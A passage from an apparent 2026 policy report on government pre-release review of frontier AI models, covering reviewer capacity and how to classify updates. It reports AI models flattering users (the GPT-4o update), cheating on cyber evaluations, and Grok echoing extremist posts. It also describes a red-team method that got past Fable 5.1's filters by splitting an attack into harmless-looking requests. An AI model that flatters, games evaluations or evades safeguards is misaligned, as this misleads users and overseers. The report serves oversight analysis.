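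By 7 July the US government had given GPT-5.6 what a source called the green light, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI announced that night that it would launch the model on Thursday, 9 July, and it did so, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described the talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth" in which OpenAI made many changes. Nobody has published what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 13 days was spent on useful repairs.

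### How long the two holds lasted

Press accounts differ on whether the Fable episode lasted two weeks, nineteen days or three weeks, but the companies' own documents establish most of the dates. A notice about the suspension that Anthropic wrote for its models, reproduced by Willison (2026), gives the same four dates for Fable 5 as the company's public statements.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
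|---|---|---|
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 26 June, to about 20 organisations |
| Government action | Binding order on 12 June | Request before the launch |
| Government clearance | 30 June | By 7 July |
| Open to the public | 1 July | 9 July |
| Time until clearance | 18 days | 11 days |
| Time until public access | 19 days | 13 days |

The government allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, after 14 days. Even after the controls ended, the model was available only to approved institutions in the United States.

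A record-setting model has typically led for about seven weeks, so 19 days is almost 40 percent of that time and 13 days is about a quarter. Both periods are much shorter than a drug review but too long for a developer to ignore. Neither involved a queue. Officials were handling two companies, and cabinet members took part in the talks, so the 13-day hold is weak evidence of how long an ordinary office would take with several applications at once.

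The two cases also affected customers differently. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model they had never used, while Anthropic's customers lost one they had already started to build into their work, with a few hours' warning at most. President Macron told the G7 summit in June that if the United States could cut off access to American AI from one day to the next, it would damage both the economies that relied on it and the companies that sold it. A predictable review before release would have spared Anthropic's customers some of that disruption, if officials could not later reverse their decision over a fault they had known about.

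### Releases after July

The five leading American developers released at least eight flagship models between mid-July and the end of November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. No government refusal of any of these models appears to have become public, nor any hold like the two in the summer. No public list shows which of them the government reviewed.

The pace of releases is weak evidence of whether reviews delayed them. Those eight flagships arrived about 17 days apart on average, compared with about 15 days for the 15 released between December 2025 and mid-July, so reviews did not stop releases. But the government could have delayed every model by the same amount without changing the gaps between them.

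Individual release dates don't show whether a model went through a full review either. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A full 30-day review of Opus 5.5 ending on its release date would have started before Fable 5.1 was released. The reviews may have overlapped, but it is equally possible that officials took less time or decided that Opus 5.5 was not covered. Anthropic also gave selected partners Fable 5.2 before its public launch. This resembles the partner stage in the executive order, but Anthropic had done the same with Mythos Preview in April, before the order existed.

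CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften or hide findings that the industry dislikes. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders could more easily judge which view is right if the centre still published its results.

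For each release, the government could publish the date it received the model, the date it finished its review and the launch date the developer had planned when it applied. These dates would be enough to calculate how long the review delayed the launch.

### Voluntary, or licensing in all but name

The administration's case that its system is voluntary starts with the text of the order, which does not require developers to submit a model or penalize them for releasing one without doing so. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its preview as voluntary and contrasted it with the order against Anthropic. The framework excludes open models and probably many smaller developers, which would be odd for a licensing system. The company accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. According to the official account of Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued a binding order only after Anthropic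 refused to cooperate.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same view. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form with mandatory implications. The government is also a large customer for AI, which gives it another way to reward or punish developers.

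No developer is known to have declined a request and released its model anyway, which would be the best test of whether the requests are voluntary. They would be voluntary, as described, if the government then did nothing, but the critics would be right if it sent an export-control letter the next day. OpenAI had to guess how the government would respond.

OpenAI could legally have launched on 26 June without an answer from officials, which a pre-approval law would have forbidden, but it waited until they agreed. For these two companies in June and July, the system worked much like licensing, except that they had no published standard to meet, no deadline for an answer and no clear route of appeal. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is still true under the August framework, because the known facts fit routine technical cooperation as well as they fit a permit system.

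The absence of rules matters even if officials act in good faith. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the government shapes the industry case by case without stating what it requires. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a White House that names one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the other's. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but argues that no outsider would find out if it did.

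The disagreement about the remedy is smaller than these arguments suggest. The Center for American Progress, the Atlantic Council and Anthropic all object mainly to the government having this power without rules for its use. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Atlantic Council wants quick executive reforms followed by legislation that would bind later administrations too. Anthropic protested against the order but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

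### China's filing system

China has published much more about its procedure. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so research and internal use are exempt. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes any general chatbot.

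A company cannot properly open such a service until the regulator has accepted its filing, so the regulator in effect has to approve the service, although a filing is formally a record and not a licence. The company applies through the regulator's office in its province, which examines the application before sending it to the national office. The company submits its own safety assessment, its terms of service, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also test the model themselves by putting questions to it.

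TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, explains what the assessment should contain. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of other people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. People must check at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96 percent acceptable. A national standard with a similar structure replaced this one in November 2025.

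These numbers give a developer a published target, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not have, but the outcome is still not fully predictable. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company failed its first attempt, was given no clear explanation, asked its peers what might be wrong, and passed on its second attempt after a process that took months.

China's rules place few requirements on updates. If details in the algorithm section of a filing change, the provider has ten working days to amend them. Under the 2024 standard, the provider should repeat its own safety assessment after an "important" update to a model, but the standard doesn't define "important" or require the provider to wait for a new approval each time. An older rule on services that influence public opinion requires a new assessment if new technology greatly changes that influence. China therefore mostly approves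 the service once and leaves the provider to judge later versions, a rough form of tiered review. Applications that only use a model already on file go through a simpler registration with the local office.

The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 105 applications. By the end of March 2025 the national total was 346. These figures count services rather than frontier models, and many of the services are narrow-purpose chatbots from banks, hospitals and other businesses. The regulator doesn't publish the services it rejects or keeps waiting, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or an average processing time.

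Filing probably slowed the release of the first Chinese chatbots. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and let invited users try it, but opened it to everyone only 168 days later, on 31 August, among the first group of services to complete the filing process. Filing caused only part of that delay, and how much is unknown, because the rules were not yet final and Baidu was still improving the product.

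There is little sign of a similar effect in 2026. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Fable 5 was offline, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a week after the public launch of GPT-5.6. According to the National Law Review, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of both American models. Chinese models still trail the American record on average, but limited access to advanced chips is a more likely reason than the filing requirement, which companies mainly have to meet once per service.

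Chinese developers may also be able to reach part of their audience without waiting. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and publishing a model's weights for programmers around the world is not clearly such a service. A developer could release the weights first and offer the new model in its Chinese chatbot later. The filing would then delay the chatbot but not the model's release date.

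China's record shows that a state can process hundreds of filings without visibly holding back its leading developers. Its test consists mainly of questions and answers about forbidden content, which a company can prepare and run in advance. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network, or would hide its intentions from a tester, requires different experiments, and the published Chinese standards specify no time for them.

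## Whether reviewers could keep up

Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities can take specialists days or weeks. An authority that required such tests could become a bottleneck by reviewing fewer models in a year than developers submit, or by reviewing them all but holding each one for too long.

### How many reviews would be open at once

The number of reviews in progress follows from a rule in the mathematics of queues, known as Little's law:

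*average number of reviews in progress = submissions per year × average length of a review in years*

In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little (2011) notes that the law is exact over a finite period, so an authority could check it against a single year's records. The law holds whether models arrive evenly or in bunches.

For illustration, the authority might receive 12, 45 or 90 submissions a year. Twelve is one a month, 45 is about twice the number of flagship releases in the year to November 2026, and 90 is close to the count of all notable models. If each review takes 30 days, the authority would have about 1, 4 or 7 reviews in progress on an average day (for 45 submissions, 45 × 30/365 ≈ 4). If each review takes ten months, the FDA's target for a standard drug review, it would have about 10, 38 or 75 in progress.

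A large agency could manage 75 open files. But a record-setting model has typically kept first place for about seven weeks, so six newer record-holders might appear during a ten-month review. Thirty-day reviews look much more manageable, but these figures are averages, and an authority with just enough staff for the average workload would fall behind.

### Why models wait even when there are enough reviewers

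Suppose the authority has one team, which reviews one model at a time in order of arrival. It needs a week per model on average, so it can finish 52 a year. Models arrive at random, and the reviews vary in length: about half take less than five days, and one in twenty takes more than three weeks. The simplest model of a queue then gives the average time from submission to decision:

*time in years = 1 / (reviews the team can finish in a year − submissions in a year)*

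At 12 submissions a year, a model takes an average of 1/40 of a year, or 1.3 weeks, from submission to the end of its review, including about two days waiting for the team. At 45, it takes 1/7 of a year, or 7.4 weeks, and more than six of those weeks are spent waiting. The wait is this long even though the team has seven spare weeks a year, because it can't use an idle week in January to review models that arrive in April. At 90, the backlog grows by 38 models a year without limit.

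With 45 submissions, the team eventually reviews every model developers send it, but the average model would wait longer for a decision than a record-setting model typically stays in first place.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly a week, the average of 7.4 weeks would fall to 4.2. A new authority would start without a backlog, so its first applicants would wait less than the long-run average. Developers might respond to a long queue by combining several updates into one submission, which would stop the backlog from growing forever.

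Bunched submissions make the waits longer. If models arrived at random in groups of three, with the same yearly total, the average time from submission to answer would double, to about 15 weeks at 45 submissions a year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released models on 1, 2 and 3 September 2026. If they had submitted them on those days to a single team with no backlog that took exactly a week per model, they would have waited 7, 13 and 19 days for their answers.

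Adding review teams greatly shortens the wait for a decision. The table gives the average number of weeks from submission to decision, assuming each team still averages a week per review and models arrive one at a time.

| Submissions a year | One team | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 90 | No limit | 4.0 | 1.3 |

At 45 submissions a year, a second team would shorten the average wait by more than six weeks, but more than half the time each team would have no model to review. A finance ministry might see this as waste and cut the second team.

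Adding more teams can't bring the time below a week, because each review takes that long, but putting more people on each team might. Charnock and colleagues say longer access provides more expert hours, assuming the number of testers stays the same. A bigger team could supply some of those hours in fewer days, but it can't run a new test until someone has designed it, or retest a model until the developer has repaired it.

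### A 30-day hold and a seven-week lead

A week is also much shorter than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU Code and than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. A 30-day hold is about 60 percent of a seven-week lead.

How much of that lead the developer loses depends on whether its rivals' models are held too. Say a developer has a record-setting model ready on 1 March, and a rival will have a better one ready on 19 April. If the authority holds only the first model for 30 days, it goes on sale on 31 March and leads for 19 days instead of 49. If the authority holds both for 30 days, the rival's model goes on sale on 19 May and the first developer still leads for 49 days, though its sales start a month late. A national rule would therefore shorten the developer's lead over foreign rivals but not over domestic ones.

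The hold is also shorter than the review if reviewers start while the developer is still finishing the model. Starting a 30-day review 20 days early, for example, would shorten the hold to 10 days and cut the loss to about a fifth of the lead. The early results count only if the checkpoint reviewed is close enough to the final one. A developer that can sell to selected partners during the hold loses even less.

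Working in parallel does not increase throughput and may reduce it. If repeating tests after late changes to the models made the average review 20 percent longer, the single team in the example could finish only 43 models a year instead of 52. With 45 submissions a year, the backlog would then grow without limit. For a few months, accepting early checkpoints could therefore shorten the hold on each model, but by the end of the year the authority could have a queue.

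### What the two public testers have to work with

NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, which is the best public measure of its output. At a steady pace since the start of 2024, that would be about 17 a year, more than the lowest of the three workloads but far below the other two. The current rate may be higher. But the total includes work on models already on the market, and an evaluation may cover much less than an approval would need to.

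The figure is hard to update because few of CAISI's findings are now public. On 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre evidently kept testing, since in July the AI Security Institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks.

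The British institute is much bigger. It had roughly 100 employees in May, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and its website now lists more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would mean CAISI had around 30 people.

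Press comparisons of CAISI's budget with that of Britain's AI Security Institute differ because some include a loan to CAISI. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund brought its budget to about $15 million. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million, almost six times CAISI's budget with the loan. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* leaves out the loan and describes CAISI's $10 million as about one-eighth of the British figure.

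UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on two years of testing more than 30 advanced models, or about 15 a year. CAISI's rough figure is similar, although it counts evaluations rather than models. UK AISI can also work quickly. It released findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it, and The New York Times reported that the institute's staff got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Transformer noted that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This may understate CAISI's contribution, since some of its work is classified and companies choose what to publish.

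Computing power is another limit. UK AISI warned in July that lower-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, so the problem is probably worse for smaller testers.

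### How many specialists the work would take

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The table assumes that each review takes 30 days on average and occupies a team of 12 specialists, a number chosen only for illustration. It shows how many teams would keep the average wait for a free team under four days, under the same assumptions as the one-team queue.

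| Submissions a year | Reviews in progress | Teams needed | Specialists | Staff cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0 | 3 | 36 | $13 million |
| 45 | 3.7 | 6 | 72 | $25 million |
| 90 | 7.4 | 10 | 120 | $42 million |

The spare teams matter as much here as in the one-week example. With 45 submissions, four teams would be just enough to finish the year's reviews, but the average model would wait about 12 weeks for a team to become free.

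On these assumptions, 12 reviews a year would take slightly more people than CAISI seems to employ, and CAISI has other duties, such as studying foreign models and helping to write standards. UK AISI has enough technical staff for 45 reviews, but it would have to give up much of its research, and it took nearly three years to reach that size. The table also leaves out the cost of writing new tests, which IFP expects to exceed the cost of running them. IFP thinks a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, but this looks optimistic now that Opus 4.6 has solved nearly every problem in Cybench.

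Automation would reduce these numbers, but it is unclear by how much, because people still have to judge what the model did. IFP notes that evaluators may have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that a tester who looks only at an agent's final answer can miss a huge mistake along the way. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a score that nobody has checked may be of little use.

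### Money and hiring

Congress could remove the budget limit fairly easily. IFP thinks CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it.

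Fees could provide the money without a yearly vote on how much to spend. To raise $84 million from 45 submissions, the authority would have to charge about $1.9 million each, less than half of what the FDA charges for a new drug application with clinical data. The largest developers could easily pay that. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Fee revenue would rise with the number of submissions, so a busy year would pay for more reviewers. Fees would also give developers a reason not to submit every small update separately. Small developers might need a discount, like the one the FDA gives small medical device companies.

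IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could fund work at NIST. This arrangement would be harder to defend for an authority that approves models, because a company that gives voluntarily can threaten to stop funding it.

Hiring is a harder problem than funding. UK AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the salary IFP assumes for CAISI. The New York Times describes people turning down pay packages worth millions at AI companies to work at the British institute. IFP says CAISI can pay senior researchers more than the usual federal ceiling. But CAISI's staff must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST, and the House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" it may hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew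 that one too.

Recent events have probably not helped recruitment. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April after four days, his replacement resigned within months, and AP reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre. They make up about a tenth of its staff of roughly 30, although they might go on doing similar work.

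The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the government get around federal hiring rules by funding a separate research centre. The centre could recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. That would help the government compete for specialists, but it would not by itself increase their number.

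### Accredited private testers

Private testers could do some of the reviews, much as Ball's private regulators would handle supervision. A draft bill from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have CAISI license independent organisations to audit models. According to Transformer, developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, so the draft is far from pre-approval.

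*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme with certificates for different specialities, and a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major changes such as new releases when they happen, and use automated monitoring for everything that changes faster. This would spread the work more evenly over the year, because reviewers would already know the company when a new model arrived. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which might get some of the auditing work. However, the paper also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, and for the field to urgently seek ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

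Private firms can already help to build tests. In October 2026, Scale published a chemistry benchmark, developed with CAISI, that is intended to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Sharing the reviewing work with private firms would require a common standard, because developers could otherwise choose the most lenient tester. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards CAISI would test against.

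Licensing doesn't itself train new auditors, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protection, and that the work is concentrated in well-funded places. Demand for auditors is also rising. The companies that signed the September accord are to hire external auditors by the end of December, Illinois will require annual audits, and California's new proposals include independent monitors for AI laboratories. An American approval authority would compete for many of the same people.

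An authority would therefore run short of skilled reviewers first. At IFP's estimated cost, CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than 30, so the budget is the limit for now, but a larger budget would not produce 72 specialists in a year. The length of the hold would become the main constraint only once the authority had enough people to start each review promptly.

Until then, the quickest way to free up reviewers is to give fewer models a long review. If 23 of 90 submissions needed 30 days and the other 67 needed seven days, the authority would have about three reviews in progress at once, instead of about seven if all 90 needed 30 days.

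## Whether small updates can be told from large ones

Giving most updates a short review saves time only if the authority can identify the risky ones before anyone has seen what they do. Two failures in 2025 show why this is hard. OpenAI expected its change to be subtle, and xAI later blamed its failure on a change it had not known it was making.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

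OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each update, it trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, with scores on several measures as the reward. Staff separately test many small changes to this process, then combine them in one new model.

The April update combined changes in how OpenAI used customer feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

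The new version did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly checked whether the model might help malicious users, and no test used in the release decision measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it.

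The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Under the three-tier illustration, this update would probably have received a seven-day review, because it changed the weights without an obvious gain in any dangerous ability. A full review might have missed the fault too, since it would have focused on abilities such as hacking. The more serious problem was that nobody had a test for the behaviour that changed. A law about catastrophic risk could reasonably leave flattery to the company, but a more dangerous tendency could go undetected in the same way.

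### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a software update from the night before that had accidentally restored old instructions. These included a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and directions to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the reply engaging. xAI found that these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing to join in.

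xAI said the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The faulty update ran for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline. An authority that reviewed only changes to weights would not have reviewed this update.

xAI had also changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, on purpose a few days earlier. The new prompt told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. On the day of the incident, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about that change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Grok's behaviour came from the accident and how much from the deliberate edit.

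After an incident in May, xAI introduced controls to stop employees from changing the system prompt without permission, and promised to publish the prompt and monitor Grok constantly, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. These measures did not prevent the July failure, which xAI traced to different code.

Requiring full review of every change to a model's instructions would cover many harmless edits and delay fixes. OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was a change to the system prompt, made late on a Sunday night.

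### One model, two scores

The software around a model, called a harness, can affect the model's abilities as much as instructions affect its behaviour. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, gave GPT-6 Astra a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, published on the same day.

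The first harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare developers, lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the first harness at maximum effort and 99.9 percent with the second at a lower effort setting. At that lower setting, Astra scored 54.8 percent with the first harness, so the harness made a difference of about 45 points. The 99.9 percent result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

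OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing those two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the general point.

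These differences can easily mislead anyone comparing two models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people, The Next Web included, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. A regulator could make the opposite mistake by testing a new model with a weak harness, calling it a small update, and then ignoring a better harness that the developer added a month later.

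A harness might matter much less on a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or biology, than on puzzle games. But an authority would have to test the model with the best harness it could get before assuming that unchanged weights meant unchanged abilities.

### What an approval of Fable 5.1 would cover

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's system card. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky cybersecurity request, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable's results on such tasks are therefore almost the same as the older model's, and Anthropic did not report them separately.

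In one test without those safeguards, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Some of the browser's usual defences were missing from the test. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 would count as a small update if measured as a product but a large one if measured by its weights.

If an approval covered only the weights, Anthropic could remove Fable's safeguards without seeking further approval. Approving each complete product would prevent that, but Anthropic might have to renew the approval every time it adjusted a classifier. A workable compromise would be to approve the weights once and attach conditions for each group of users. The public might get the model only with filters that blocked a stated share of harmful requests, while vetted security teams could use it without filters.

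Even then, the authority would have to decide when a filter had become weaker. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so many tricks for getting past the filter reach only this "safety margin", not the dangerous requests beyond it. Narrowing the margin would help legitimate users but bring the limit closer to real misuse.

Fable 5.1's filters blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, and they let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic considers mainly useful to defenders. The new filters resisted Anthropic's own automated attacks about as well as the old ones. Whether they were a weaker safeguard or a more accurate one depends on how much searching source code for vulnerabilities helps attackers.

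Conditions on one product also can't fully control what people do with several. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working attack from it alone. In four sessions, the testers got one by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable, which would make the finding less worrying.

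### Six possible triggers for full review

| Trigger | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | New instructions, harnesses and safeguards, which may need no training | Split the training among several updates |
| A jump in general benchmark scores | Changes in behaviour, and gains on tests that models have nearly mastered | Report results from a weak harness |
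| A higher score for a dangerous ability | Dangers that nobody has a test for | Make little effort to draw out the model's full ability |
| New tools or wider access | A more capable model with the same tools and users | Let customers connect the tools themselves |
| Weaker safeguards | A more capable model behind the same safeguards | Loosen one filter, tighten another and call the result an improvement |
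| The developer's own judgement | Effects that the developer doesn't expect | Call a large change small |

Training compute is the easiest trigger to define, but it would have missed Grok's instructions and Astra's second harness. EU law partly addresses this by also letting the European Commission decide that a model poses systemic risk because of what it can do. But Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice, because the EU's AI Office has limited resources and needs a clear way to choose which models to examine.

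A benchmark also stops working as a trigger once models have nearly mastered it, as Opus 4.6 did with Cybench. Mythos 5.1 scored 98 percent on the Firefox test. If Mythos 5.1 became the reference, no later model could beat its score by more than the two-point margin in the three-tier illustration, so that test could never trigger another full review.

Changing a test can also change a model's score when the model itself has not changed. After Anthropic recently updated the software for a test of practical virology knowledge, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but under a strict two-point rule, Mythos 5's new score would have counted as a significant gain.

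A trigger based on new tools would catch some changes that test scores miss, such as giving a chatbot the ability to send email or make payments. It would work best when the developer controls the tools. If customers can connect their own, a model may gain abilities that neither the developer nor the authority has reviewed.

The developer knows the most about a change and can weigh all these signals together. It already uses its own judgement to decide how closely to examine some models. Anthropic says that for models that don't push the frontier, it may skip demanding work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This saves time, but the company has to judge, without running the trial, that the result would change nothing.

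None of the first five triggers would clearly have identified the GPT-4o update, and the sixth failed even though OpenAI appears to have acted in good faith. Requiring full review for any update that met at least one of the six would catch more problems than relying on a single trigger, but if most updates met at least one, the tiers would save the authority little time.

### Counting small changes together

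A company could avoid a threshold by making several changes that each fall just below it. The EU faces this problem with companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on legal duties of its own if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises these companies to continuously track their changes, because small ones could add up to a new model.

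Suppose the original model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which puts the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>. Three modifications of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each would be below the limit individually but above it together, at 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The three-tier illustration applies the same kind of limit to test scores. Whenever the test or its software changes, the authority has to rerun the last fully reviewed version alongside the new one, so the developer must keep that earlier version available.

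Rules are harder to enforce when a developer splits a change among different parts of the product. A developer might release new weights with a simple harness in March, a better harness in April, and a looser filter in May. Each update could look minor under a rule written for that part. To catch the combined change, the authority would have to test the whole product, as customers use it in May, against the one it last approved.

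The GPT-4o update also shows the risk of testing changes only one at a time. OpenAI tested the changes separately, though not to escape a regulator, and missed their combined effect. A useful backstop would be a full review every six months, say, of any leading model that had changed at all.

### Tests on every update

Developers can run a fixed set of automatic tests, called regression tests, on each new version and compare the results with those of the previous one. These tests are easy to repeat and don't depend on anyone's opinion of whether an update is small. They should run on the complete product, because testing Grok's underlying model alone would have missed the instructions that xAI's other software was adding.

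Outsiders can measure some of an update's effects without special access. The New York Times tested Grok repeatedly as xAI changed its instructions. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The newspaper could test each update only after its release, but a developer could ask the same questions beforehand.

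Regression tests detect only the problems that someone thought to test for. OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process after the GPT-4o episode, and said it would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release. An authority could similarly require every developer to add a test for any serious failure that occurs at one of them.

False alarms limit the number of tests a developer can use. Suppose each update has to pass 100 independent tests, and each test gives a false alarm one time in 20. An update that changed nothing would set off at least one alarm 99 percent of the time. If each test gave a false alarm only once in 1,000, that would fall to about 10 percent, but the tests would miss more real changes unless the developer ran them many more times. A sensible rule would be to repeat any test that raised an alarm before sending the update to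 a longer review.

### Random audits

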